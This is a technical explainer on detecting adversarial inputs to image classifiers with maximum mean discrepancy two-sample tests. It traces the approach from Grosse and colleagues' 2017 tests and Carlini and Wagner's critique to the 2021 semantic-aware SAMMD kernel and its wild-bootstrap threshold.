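# Detecting adversarial data with maximum mean discrepancy, and the cost of rejecting whole batches

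## Adversarial examples, two-sample tests and maximum mean discrepancy

Statistical adversarial data detection (SADD) checks batches of inputs to a machine-learning classifier for tampering. The defender tests whether each incoming batch comes from the same distribution as a set of known clean inputs. If the test rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are the same, the defender treats the batch as suspect. The method needs no examples of the attack and no change to the classifier, and the defender sets the false-alarm rate in advance. The result applies to the whole batch and does not identify which inputs an attacker altered.

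*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) proposed the approach. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) stated the problem formally under the name SADD, which papers from 2026 shorten to SAD. Most of this work uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure the distance between distributions.

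### Clean and adversarial examples

A clean example is an unmodified input from the distribution the developers trained the classifier for. An adversarial example is a clean example that an attacker has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. For images, it usually caps the change to each pixel value. These values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each one by at most 8, which people rarely notice. Some papers instead cap the Euclidean length of the whole change.

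Finding such an input is an optimisation problem. Take a clean image x with true label l, a classifier f, and a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the right label. In the version that Gao and colleagues use, the attacker looks for

x̃ = the image x′ that maximises ℓ(f(x′), l), subject to |x′ − x| ≤ ε at every pixel.

A white-box attacker knows the classifier's parameters and can compute the gradient of the loss, meaning the direction in which to push each pixel. A black-box attacker sees only the classifier's outputs. Six attacks recur in the literature on detection:

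- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.
- BIM, the basic iterative method, takes many smaller steps of the same kind and recomputes the gradient each time.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, works like BIM but starts from a random point within the budget.
- C&W, after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, minimises an objective that trades the size of the change against a term rewarding misclassification, typically toward a chosen label.
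- Square is a black-box attack that alters square patches at random and keeps the alterations that worsen the classifier's scores.
- AutoAttack runs three white-box attacks together with Square, and has become a standard yardstick for robustness.

### The two-sample test

The defender holds a reference set X of n inputs drawn from the distribution P of clean examples, and receives a batch Y of m inputs drawn from an unknown distribution Q. The null hypothesis is that the batch is distributed like clean data (P = Q), and the alternative is that it is not (P ≠ Q). A two-sample test decides between these hypotheses using only X and Y. It computes a number from the two sets, called the test statistic, and rejects the null hypothesis when the statistic exceeds a threshold.

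Such a test can go wrong in two ways. It can reject an entirely clean batch, and the probability of this is the false-alarm rate, or Type I error, which the defender caps at a chosen level α, commonly 0.05. It can also accept a batch that differs from clean data. Test power is the probability of avoiding this second error, so a test with a power of 0.9 rejects nine in ten of the batches that differ. Neither figure means much alone. Gao and colleagues point out that a procedure that rejects every batch would do very well on adversarial data, but it would be worthless because it would also reject every clean batch.

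A rejection is evidence only that the distributions differ. As Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *USAD*, the null hypothesis is that the distributions are equal, with no reference to attacks, so a harmless change in the data can also cause a rejection. Photographs from a new camera might do this. The reference set therefore needs to represent the clean data that actually arrives.

Acceptance is weak evidence too, because no two-sample test can guarantee a given power at a fixed sample size without assumptions about how P and Q differ. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) show why with a short construction in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, the paper that set out the MMD test in full. They draw m² points from P and let Q be the distribution that picks one of those points at random. Q differs from P because it can produce only m² different values. But with probability above 0.6, m draws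 from Q contain no repeats, and they are then distributed exactly like m draws from P. An attacker doesn't need to build anything so contrived. In practice, what a test can detect depends on how well its statistic suits the difference between P and Q.

### Kernels, mean embeddings and MMD

Images have thousands of pixel values, which is too many dimensions to estimate a probability density with realistic amounts of data. MMD doesn't require a density estimate because it is computed from similarities between pairs of inputs.

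A kernel k(a, b) is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, which for numbers is

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2σ²).

It equals 1 when a and b are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. With σ = 1, it is 0.61 for two numbers at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 3.

What makes kernels useful here is that each one corresponds to a list of features φ, possibly infinitely long, for which k(a, b) is the inner product of φ(a) and φ(b). Nobody has to write the features down, because every calculation goes through k. The mean embedding of a distribution P, written μ_P, is the average of φ(x) over inputs x drawn from P. It turns a whole distribution into one point in the feature space, and MMD is the distance between two such points:

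MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖.

How much information the mean embedding keeps about a distribution depends on the kernel. With k(a, b) = ab, the only feature of a number is the number itself, so the mean embedding is the ordinary mean and MMD is the distance between the two means. Two distributions with equal means and different spreads would then have an MMD of zero. A polynomial kernel of degree two also captures the variance but, as Gretton and colleagues remark, it can't distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance and differ in how heavy their tails are. With a characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian, MMD is zero only if P = Q. Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues (2016), in *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*, describe this as the mean embedding capturing all the information about the distribution.

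The word "maximum" comes from an equivalent definition, in which the MMD is the largest amount by which a function's average under P can exceed its average under Q, among all functions in the kernel's space with size (norm) at most 1. The function that attains this maximum is high where P puts more probability than Q and low where Q puts more. The cap on the norm forces it to be smooth.

To get a formula that a computer can evaluate, expand the squared distance into inner products. ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² equals the inner product of μ_P with itself, plus that of μ_Q with itself, minus twice that of μ_P with μ_Q. Each of these is an average of kernel values, so

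MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from Q, and E stands for the average over such draws. In words: the average similarity within P, plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity across the two. If P = Q, all three averages agree and the total is zero.

The defender has only samples, and replaces each average with one over the available pairs:

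estimate = [1 / n(n−1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / m(m−1)] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / nm] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums run over pairs with i ≠ j, and the third runs over all combinations. Leaving out the comparison of each input with itself makes the estimate unbiased, or correct on average. It also allows the estimate to be negative, although the true MMD² cannot be. The two sets may differ in size. The amount of computation grows with the square of the total number of inputs, which is manageable for batches of tens or hundreds.

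With a characteristic kernel, MMD is above zero whenever two distributions differ, but it may be too small to detect. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) proves that, for a broad class of kernels, clearly different distributions can have an arbitrarily small MMD. Its examples are pairs of distributions whose densities differ by a rapid ripple. The smooth functions that MMD uses to compare distributions cannot vary fast enough to match the ripple. With finite samples, an MMD this small is indistinguishable from sampling noise. The ripple's "frequency" is how rapidly the density varies across the input space, not how fine the texture is within an image.

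### Setting the threshold by reshuffling

How large must the estimate be before the defender rejects? The answer depends on P, on the kernel and on both set sizes, and the distribution of the estimate under the null hypothesis rarely has a usable formula. Gretton and colleagues derived thresholds from general bounds, which are safe but conservative, and from approximations for large samples. Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, report that permutation testing is now the usual method. It goes as follows:

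1. Compute the MMD² estimate for the actual X and Y.
2. Pool all n + m inputs and shuffle them.
3. Treat the first n as a new reference set and the other m as a new batch, and compute the estimate again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are R reshuffled estimates.
5. Count how many of them are at least as large as the actual one. Call this number b.
6. Compute the p-value (1 + b) / (1 + R), and reject the null hypothesis if it is at most α.

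If the batch is clean, the labels "reference" and "batch" are arbitrary, and the actual split is one of many that chance could have produced, so its estimate is equally likely to take any rank among the R + 1 values. It therefore lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. If the batch differs from the reference set, shuffling mixes the two kinds of input and shrinks the estimate, so the actual estimate is large by comparison.

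The 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the actual split as one of the possible shuffles. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that without it, p-values of exactly zero can occur by chance. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none of them had any effect. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, give the full proof that the false-alarm rate stays at or below α when the test includes the original ordering, however few random shuffles it uses. Using few shuffles does reduce the test's power, and with fewer than 19 the p-value cannot reach 0.05.

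The guarantee assumes that the pooled data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Strictly, this is the null hypothesis of a permutation test, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it, but twenty consecutive frames of one video pooled with a reference set of unrelated photographs do not, and the test may well reject the frames even though they are all clean. The guaranteed rate also applies to each test separately, so a defender who tests a stream of clean batches at α = 0.05 should expect to flag up to one in twenty.

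### An example with four points

Let the inputs be plain numbers, with reference set X = {0, 1}, batch Y = {3, 4} and kernel exp(−(a − b)²/2). Within each set there is one pair, at distance 1, so each of the first two terms is 0.607. The four cross pairs have distances 3, 4, 2 and 3 and kernel values 0.011, 0.000, 0.135 and 0.011. Twice their average is 0.079. The estimate is therefore 0.607 + 0.607 − 0.079, or about 1.13. (Had the formula compared each point with itself as well, it would have given 1.53.)

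There are only three ways to divide four points into two pairs, so the permutation test can go through all of them:

| Split | Similarity within the two sets | Twice the average similarity across | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {3, 4} (actual) | 1.213 | 0.079 | 1.13 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 4} | 0.022 | 0.674 | −0.65 |
| {0, 4} and {1, 3} | 0.136 | 0.618 | −0.48 |

The actual split gives by far the largest value, but its p-value is 1/3 because one split in three gives a value that high. Moving the batch further away, for example to Y = {1000, 1001}, would not lower the p-value.

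For two sets of n inputs each, there are C(2n, n) ways to choose which inputs go into the first set. Exchanging the two sets doesn't change the estimate, so only half of those choices give distinct values, as Phipson and Smyth note for symmetric statistics of this kind. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2 / C(2n, n), which is 1/3 for n = 2, 1/10 for n = 3 and 1/35, or about 0.029, for n = 4. A test at the 5% level with sets of equal size needs at least four inputs in each set before it can reject.

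A larger reference set relaxes this limit. With 100 reference inputs and a batch of two, there are 5,151 possible splits, which is more than enough. The test is then limited by its statistical power.

### How power grows with the batch

For two sets of equal size n, with n large, Wei and colleagues give the approximation

power ≈ Φ( √n · MMD²/σ₁ − c/(√n · σ₁) ).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, σ₁ determines the estimate's standard deviation when P and Q differ (roughly σ₁/√n), and c is the rejection threshold for n times the estimate. As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, and power depends mainly on the first, which is √n times the signal-to-noise ratio MMD²/σ₁. If that ratio halves, the defender needs about four times as many inputs to get the same power.

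The ratio depends on the kernel. According to Wei and colleagues, a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels detects pixel-level shifts reasonably well in simple, aligned images such as MNIST's handwritten digits, but would need huge samples to detect differences of meaning in complex natural images. Later detectors therefore learn the kernel from data or apply it to something other than pixels.

### Why the test needs a batch

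If the defender wants to test a single input, m = 1 and the unbiased estimate is undefined, because the within-batch term has no pairs to average and its divisor, m(m − 1), is zero.

The biased estimator, which does compare each input with itself, can still be computed for a single input y. It equals the average similarity within X, plus k(y, y), minus twice the average similarity between y and the members of X. With a Gaussian kernel, k(y, y) is always 1, and the first term does not involve y, so only the last term varies with y. The statistic is then an outlier score, and the permutation test only ranks y against the reference inputs by how isolated each one is. An adversarial image lies within ε of its clean original, so its average pixel similarity to the reference images will usually be close to the original's. Because clean images differ from one another far more than an attack changes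 any of them, its rank will hardly change.

In a batch, those differences between images tend to average out, while a small shift shared by the adversarial inputs remains. This averaging produces the √n in the power formula. It is also why Grosse and colleagues called the inability to work input by input the main limitation of statistical tests, since a single input gives too little information about the distribution it was drawn from.

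The averaging permanently removes information about individual inputs. The estimate depends on Y only through sums over all its members, so swapping any two of them leaves it unchanged. The test returns one p-value for the whole batch, even when only a fraction of its inputs are adversarial.

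## The first test and its failure on natural images (2017)

Batch testing began with Grosse and colleagues' argument that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the one a classifier learns. Because the training set is finite, a classifier only approximates the true distribution of each class, and adversarial examples exploit the errors in that approximation. Grosse and colleagues reasoned that if these examples followed the learned distribution, the classifier would not mislabel them. A consistent two-sample test, which detects any difference given enough data, should then be able to distinguish the two distributions.

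This argument doesn't set a minimum size for the difference, so "enough data" could mean fifty inputs or fifty million. Experiments were needed to find out how many.

### Distances between clean and altered data

Grosse and colleagues used three datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. DREBIN covers 129,013 Android applications, 5,560 of them malicious, and the team described each application by 955 yes-or-no features. MicroRNA holds five measurements for each of 3,966 blood serum samples, some from breast cancer patients. The classifiers were neural networks, decision trees, linear support vector machines (SVMs) and logistic regression.

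The team used FGSM and three other attacks. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) changes only the few features that matter most to the classifier's output. The SVM attack moves an input across a linear SVM's boundary between classes. The decision-tree attack looks for the nearest branch that leads to another class and changes the features needed to send the input there.

Before running any test, the team measured how far each attack moved the MNIST data. They used MMD with a Gaussian kernel and the energy distance, a closely related measure computed directly from distances between inputs. For comparison, they also measured the effect of ordinary image edits. The values below are averages over random sets of 1,000 images.

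| Change to the images | MMD | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (training images against test images) | 0.105 | 130.9 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.07 | 0.281 | 157.9 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.275 | 0.603 | 214.0 |
| SVM attack, ε = 0.25 | 0.524 | 186.3 |
| JSMA, about 20 pixels changed | 0.140 | 137.6 |
| Decision-tree attack, about 1 pixel changed | 0.100 | 130.7 |
| Mirroring | 0.306 | 135.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 1.021 | 128.5 |

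Both distances grow with the size of the perturbation. The decision-tree attack fools the classifier but leaves both distances at the level of unmodified data. Blurring raises the MMD more than any of the attacks does. MMD on raw pixels therefore responds to how much the pixels change, whether or not the change misleads a classifier.

The larger FGSM budget, 0.275, is also very large by later standards. It is more than a quarter of the 0-to-1 pixel range, while a budget of 8/255 is about 3%.

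### How many inputs the test needed

Grosse and colleagues computed the biased MMD estimate, approximated its distribution under the null hypothesis with 10,000 rounds of resampling, and rejected at p-values below 0.05. They repeated each test 200 times on fresh random samples and counted an attack as "confidently detected" at a given sample size only if all 200 runs rejected. This standard is demanding, since 200 rejections out of 200 imply a power of roughly 0.985 or more. On clean data, the test accepted the null hypothesis about 95% of the time at every sample size, as expected.

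These were the smallest samples of adversarial inputs that met the standard:

| Dataset | FGSM | JSMA | SVM attack | Decision-tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | not detected with 500 |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | no result | 50 |

Fifty inputs were enough in most cases, and ten were enough for the SVM attack. The sample sizes track the distances in the first table, and the test missed the attack that moved MNIST least. The only sizes that appear are 10, 50 and 100, so each is probably an upper bound on the number of inputs needed.

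Two of the DREBIN results are less impressive than they look. The dataset's features are all 0 or 1, but FGSM and the SVM attack produce values in between. The team acknowledged that such inputs are easy to spot without a statistical test.

The team also tested each class separately, reasoning that a single digit varies less than all ten together. On MNIST this cut the sample size needed to detect JSMA from 100 to 50. They grouped the adversarial inputs either by their original class or by the class the model wrongly assigned. The paper's text and table contradict each other about which grouping worked better. This matters because a defender with an unlabelled batch knows only the assigned class.

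### An extra class for single inputs

Grosse and colleagues described the test as a tool for studying adversarial examples, not a complete defence. They said it could reveal that an attack was under way, but not which inputs were involved. They also tried running the kernel test on single inputs, along with several simpler outlier rules, but many of these methods failed on high-dimensional data. When they mixed clean inputs into adversarial samples, the test rejected less often as the clean share rose, and it was weakest when the sample was also small.

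They therefore added a second mechanism that tests each input separately. They trained a classifier, generated adversarial examples against it, and then trained a new classifier with an additional output, the outlier class, for adversarial inputs. Adversarial examples made up one third of each training batch. An MNIST model built this way had ten outputs for the digits and an eleventh for adversarial inputs.

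On MNIST, the model with an outlier class flagged more than 99.7% of FGSM examples at budgets of 0.2 and above, and about 84% of JSMA examples. It flagged 0.5% of clean test images, and accuracy on clean images fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. On DREBIN, the outlier class did not stop JSMA, but the attacker had to change an average of 5.8 features instead of 2.3.

The outlier class can judge a single input, but unlike the MMD test it must be trained on examples of an attack, and what it learned from one attack did not always transfer to another. A model trained only on JSMA examples flagged 96.6% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.275, but one trained only on FGSM examples flagged fewer than 10% of JSMA examples and misclassified the rest. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field, lists as limits of the approach that the test needs 50 to 100 examples and that the outlier class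 remains vulnerable to new attacks.

### A stronger attack and harder images

In May 2017, three months after the first paper, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner released *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, which evaluated ten detection methods from seven papers, including the MMD test and the outlier class. They used their own C&W attack because they considered FGSM and JSMA too weak to be informative. For data, they used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes.

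Their version of the problem favors the defender. The defender has two sets of images and knows that the first is entirely clean and that the second is either entirely clean or entirely adversarial. The task is to decide which. The attacker doesn't know that a detector exists.

Carlini and Wagner computed the MMD between the two sets and compared it with the values from a permutation test. They first confirmed that the test accepted two clean sets. When they made the second set adversarial, the test still failed to reject, both with 100 images, apparently MNIST digits, and with all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. They concluded that "without significant modification, statistical tests will not be able to detect adversarial examples".

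For most of the ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner also considered an attacker who knows about the defence. They didn't do so for the MMD test, because it had already missed an attack that wasn't designed to evade detection.

The outlier class did better at first. After training on C&W examples, it flagged 98.5% of new ones on MNIST. But to detect 70% of them on CIFAR-10, it also had to flag 40% of clean images. An attacker who knew about the outlier class succeeded every time on MNIST, with changes only about 10% larger than before. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged in a note added to a later version of their paper that optimisation-based attacks, which take more computation, defeat their approach.

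### Why the digit results did not carry over

Between the two papers both the attack and the data changed, and each change made detection harder.

The size of the perturbation explains much of the test's failure on natural images. FGSM at ε = 0.275 moves nearly every pixel by about 70 of the 256 brightness levels. Carlini and Wagner report that their attack on an undefended MNIST classifier changed images by an average Euclidean length of 2.05, or typically about 19 levels per pixel when spread over 784 pixels. On CIFAR-10 the average length was 0.169 over 3,072 colour values, or less than one level per value. For a small shift that all the adversarial images share, MMD shrinks roughly in proportion to the shift, and the number of images needed for a given power grows with the shift's inverse square. A shift one tenth as large therefore takes about a hundred times as many images to detect.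 The C&W attack also tailors its changes to each image, so the changes may have less in common than this calculation assumes.

Attacks on MNIST digits are unusually easy to detect. Each digit sits in the middle of a black frame, and the pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero, but typical attacks change them. Carlini and Wagner found this while examining another detector, which used principal component analysis, a method that re-expresses images as combinations of a few main patterns of variation. That detector worked on MNIST because adversarial images had non-zero border pixels. On CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the whole frame, they found no detectable difference. They didn't check whether the MMD test had relied on the same artefact, but it plausibly contributed to the test's success on MNIST. When one group of images has a constant black border and the other doesn't,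 the same small difference appears in every comparison between the groups, and averaging over a batch preserves it.

Photographs have no such constant region. Two clean photographs of trucks can differ in nearly every pixel, and a test that uses a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels has to detect a change of less than one brightness level against that variation. The detectors that worked directly on pixels all failed against stronger attacks. From these failures, Carlini and Wagner drew the broader lesson that pixel values alone are a poor basis for telling images apart, which is why people use neural networks for images.

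### Identical distributions or a weak test?

The test's failure to reject on CIFAR-10 has two possible explanations, and the result alone cannot distinguish between them. Clean and adversarial images may follow the same distribution, in which case no test could separate them. The distributions may also differ, but MMD on raw pixels has too little power to detect the difference with 10,000 images.

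Other results in the same paper rule out the first explanation, that the two distributions are identical. If they were, any detector would flag the same share of adversarial images as of clean ones, apart from chance variation. Carlini and Wagner also evaluated a detector by Metzen and colleagues, a small neural network that takes the activations of the classifier's inner layers as input. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 81% of C&W examples and 28% of clean images. The outlier class flagged 70% and 40%, a smaller gap in the same direction. Both detectors raise far too many false alarms to be usable, but gaps that wide across thousands of images can't be due to chance.

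In October 2017, *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues) provided independent evidence that adversarial images differ statistically from clean ones. It trained a PixelCNN, a model that estimates how probable an image is, only on clean CIFAR-10 images, with no information about the attacks or the classifier under attack. It then ranked each new image's probability among those of the training images to get a p-value for that single image. The p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected under the null hypothesis. Adversarial images made with a budget of 8 brightness levels had systematically lower probabilities. The effect was strongest for FGSM and BIM but still clear for C&W.

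So a suitable statistic could detect the difference between the distributions on the same dataset where MMD had failed. But the difference was not specific to attacks. Song and colleagues found that random noise of the same size also made images less probable, though it reduced the classifier's accuracy far less.

The 10,000-image run may also have had a flaw. Carlini and Wagner don't say where the clean set came from. If it consisted of the originals of the adversarial images, every adversarial image had a near-copy in the other set. The two sets would then look more alike than independent samples, and the test would be less likely to reject. Grosse and colleagues had drawn their images at random from a large pool, partly so that an image and its altered copy would rarely appear together.

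These results are consistent with Carlini and Wagner's conclusion that there were "no known intrinsic properties" separating adversarial examples from ordinary images. An intrinsic property would be one that every adversarial example has, whatever the attacker does to avoid it. The gaps on CIFAR-10 came from attackers who weren't trying to avoid detection, and an attacker who knew about Metzen and colleagues' detector evaded it completely. Grosse and colleagues had made the stronger claim that adversarial examples necessarily deviate from the expected distribution, so that a test with enough data could not be fooled. The 2017 experiments left that claim open, showing only that particular attacks shifted the distribution and that MMD on raw pixels measured the shift poorly.

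Later surveys largely dropped this distinction. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) gave the MMD test its top rating for detection on MNIST but marked it as "circumventable", citing Carlini and Wagner. The test had missed an ordinary attack, whereas "circumventable" suggests an attack designed to evade it. Gao and colleagues took up the second explanation and traced the failure to the kernel and to how researchers had applied the test.

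## The 2021 repair: comparing what the classifier sees

Gao and colleagues first reproduced the failure. On CIFAR-10, the MMD test with a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels missed adversarial images from six attacks: FGSM, BIM, PGD, AutoAttack, C&W and Square. They then replaced the kernel, tuned its parameters for test power and changed the resampling method that sets the threshold. Their new test, semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD), detected images the old test had missed.

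### Three faults in the earlier tests

The first fault was the Gaussian kernel on pixels. It depends only on the distance between two images, so it treats all directions of change and all regions of image space alike. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, illustrate the problem with two distributions that each form nine clusters around the same nine centres. In one, the clusters are round, and in the other, each is stretched in its own direction. A Gaussian kernel measures distance the same way around every centre, so it needs many samples to detect the difference, whereas a kernel built on a neural network can adapt to the shape of each cluster. In a test with 400 real MNIST digits and 400 digits from a generative network, a Gaussian kernel detected the difference in 36% of runs and a neural-network kernel in 99.6%.

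Liu and colleagues had already tuned the Gaussian kernel's bandwidth in that comparison. Earlier tests for adversarial data used an untuned bandwidth, which was the second fault. If the bandwidth σ is very small, every pair of distinct images scores close to 0, and if it is very large, every pair scores close to 1. In both cases the three averages in the MMD formula nearly cancel, whatever the batch contains. The best value lies in between and depends on the difference the defender hopes to find.

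The third fault was that the permutation test assumed independent inputs, but an attacker can make many adversarial images from one original. Gao and colleagues argued that this dependence raises the false-alarm rate above its nominal level and makes the earlier tests invalid. This is the most serious of the three criticisms in theory, but it turns out to matter least.

### Semantic features

The team replaced the pixels with the classifier's own internal outputs. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, standard image classifiers with 18 and 34 layers, on clean images. The last layer of each network computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, which are the semantic features. Two very different photographs of trucks can have similar features, because training pushes the network to discard details that don't help it recognise a truck.

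This helps the test by reducing the variation among clean images of one class, which had obscured the attack in pixel space, and by increasing the effect of the attack. When Gao and colleagues plotted the features of the CIFAR-10 test images in two dimensions, the clean images clustered clearly by class, but the adversarial ones did not. In an earlier version of the paper, they also measured the MMD between clean and adversarial data at nine layers of a network, and it was larger in the last three than in any of the six convolutional layers before them.

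Using a classifier's features is convenient but not guaranteed to work. Liu and colleagues warn that a kernel borrowed from a related task works only if its features respond to the difference being tested, which is hard to know beforehand. There is good reason to expect the classifier's features to respond to an attack, because the classifier's decision depends on the image only through them. An attack that changes the decision must therefore change the features.

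### Why features move when pixels barely do

The perturbation budget does not directly limit how far the features can move. Suppose one feature is a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, with weights that all have the same size w but mixed signs. Random changes of +ε or −ε to every value mostly cancel, and the feature typically moves by about √3,072 · wε, or 55wε. An attacker who knows the weights can give each change the same sign as its weight, so that nothing cancels and the feature moves by 3,072wε, about 55 times as far on the same budget.

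Deep networks repeat this over many layers. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) explains the growth through each layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. In practice these constants exceed 1 and multiply across layers, so ten layers that can each stretch a distance by a factor of 1.5 could together stretch it by a factor of up to 58. An arbitrary small change normally grows far less than that, but an attacker searches for a change that the network amplifies.

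*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) had shown that adversarial images, altered by up to 16 brightness levels, produce strong activations inside a network in parts of the picture that contain nothing relevant. That paper describes the disturbance as growing gradually from layer to layer. More recent measurements by Yun, Masukawa and colleagues in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) suggest that most of the growth happens in one or two places. They compared clean images with altered copies and measured how much the change grew between each layer and the next, using harmless image transformations to set a normal limit for each step. Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit at some step, against 3.6% of harmlessly transformed ones. For the attacked images, the largest single step accounted for 70% of the total growth on average.

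Yun and colleagues could make this comparison because they had both copies of each image. A defender has only the incoming copy, so they can't measure how far its features have moved. They can, however, use MMD to compare the features of many incoming images with those of many clean ones.

### The SAMMD kernel

SAMMD scores the similarity of two images x and y as

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε₀) s(x, y) + ε₀] q(x, y).

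Here s is a Gaussian kernel on the semantic features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, and ε₀ is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the perturbation budget. The form comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained a new feature network for every pair of datasets. SAMMD instead takes the features from the existing classifier.

Detection depends mostly on s, but s alone would miss any difference that the classifier discards. If two different images have identical features, s gives them the maximum score of 1, and two distributions made up of such images would have an MMD of zero. Multiplying by q prevents this because q falls as the images' pixel values differ more. Liu and colleagues describe q as a safeguard against treating very distant inputs as too similar.

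The constant ε₀ deals with the opposite case, where two images have unrelated features and s is close to 0. Their score would otherwise be close to 0 however similar their pixels were. Setting ε₀ = 0.1 makes the score about 0.1 · q(x, y), so it still depends on the pixels. Liu and colleagues prove that any kernel of this form is characteristic if q is characteristic and ε₀ is above zero. MMD is then zero only when the two distributions are identical, even if the features are badly chosen. In practice this protection is weak, because a difference that appears only in the pixel term is about as hard to detect as it was for the original test.

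Because the classifier stays fixed, the defender has only three numbers to choose: ε₀ and the bandwidths of the two Gaussian kernels.

### Tuning for test power

Gao and colleagues chose the three parameters by gradient ascent, maximising an estimate of MMD²/σ₁, the signal-to-noise ratio that largely determines the test's power in large samples. They added 10⁻⁸ to the estimated variance to keep the ratio from becoming extremely large when the variance was close to zero.

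Maximising MMD² alone does not necessarily make the test more powerful. Multiplying a kernel by ten multiplies MMD² by ten, but the rejection threshold grows by the same factor, so the test's power does not change. Dividing by σ₁ removes this effect and penalises kernels that produce large but highly variable estimates. In experiments by Liu and colleagues with 400 MNIST images in each sample, a neural-network kernel trained to maximise the ratio had a power of 0.996, compared with 0.760 for one trained to maximise MMD alone. They also proved that the estimated ratio converges to the true ratio as the samples grow, so the procedure will eventually find the best kernel if there is only one.

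Gao and colleagues proved that dependence among adversarial examples multiplies the standard deviation of the estimate by a constant, provided that the dependence fades quickly enough as inputs get further apart in the sequence. Their tuning objective leaves this constant out.

A kernel can't fairly be tested on the same data used to tune it. Tuning picks up any difference between the batch and the reference set, including chance differences between two clean samples. The actual split would then look exceptional next to reshuffled splits, because the kernel was tuned only for the actual one. Retuning the kernel for every reshuffle would solve the problem but could require hundreds of training runs for a single test. SAMMD therefore divides both the reference set and the batch in two, tunes the kernel on one part of each, fixes the parameters, and runs the test on the rest.

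### Dependence and the wild bootstrap

Dependence between points can make a permutation test reject far too often. In *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014) compared sets of 500 points from the same distribution, generated with a Gibbs sampler, which produces each draw from the previous one. At a nominal level of 5%, the permutation test wrongly rejected 68% of the time. Shuffling breaks up the runs of similar points, so the reshuffled sets vary less than the originals and the threshold ends up too low.

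Their remedy, the wild bootstrap, leaves the data in order and multiplies them by random numbers. SAMMD applies it as follows:

1. Pair each reference image xᵢ with a batch image yᵢ. For every two pairs, compute Hᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(yᵢ, xⱼ). The average of these values is the MMD² estimate.
2. Generate a sequence of random multipliers with mean zero, each partly determined by the one before: Wₜ = e^(−1/l) Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) zₜ, where zₜ is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution. Subtract the sequence's average from every multiplier.
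3. Multiply each Hᵢⱼ by the multipliers for i and j, and average again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and reject the batch if at most 5% of the resulting values are as large as the original estimate.

If the batch is clean, the Hᵢⱼ scatter around zero, and the random multipliers leave the typical size of their average about the same. If the batch is adversarial, the Hᵢⱼ are positive on average. Multipliers with random signs cancel this positive average, so the original estimate is larger than most of the resampled values. The parameter l controls how slowly the multipliers change. When they change slowly, neighbouring data points get nearly equal multipliers, and the resampled values reflect the dependence between those points. On the Gibbs samples, this reduced the false-alarm rate from 68% to between 6% and 11%, depending on the variant.

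Chwialkowski and colleagues used l = 20, which gives neighbouring multipliers a correlation of 0.95, and their theory requires l to grow with the sample size. Gao and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 20 and chose l = 0.2 because it gave the false-alarm rate on clean images closest to 5%. At that value, the correlation between neighbours is e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, so the multipliers are almost independent and preserve almost none of the dependence that the method is meant to handle. The selection procedure was very unlikely to choose a larger l, because independently drawn clean images give no reason to prefer one.

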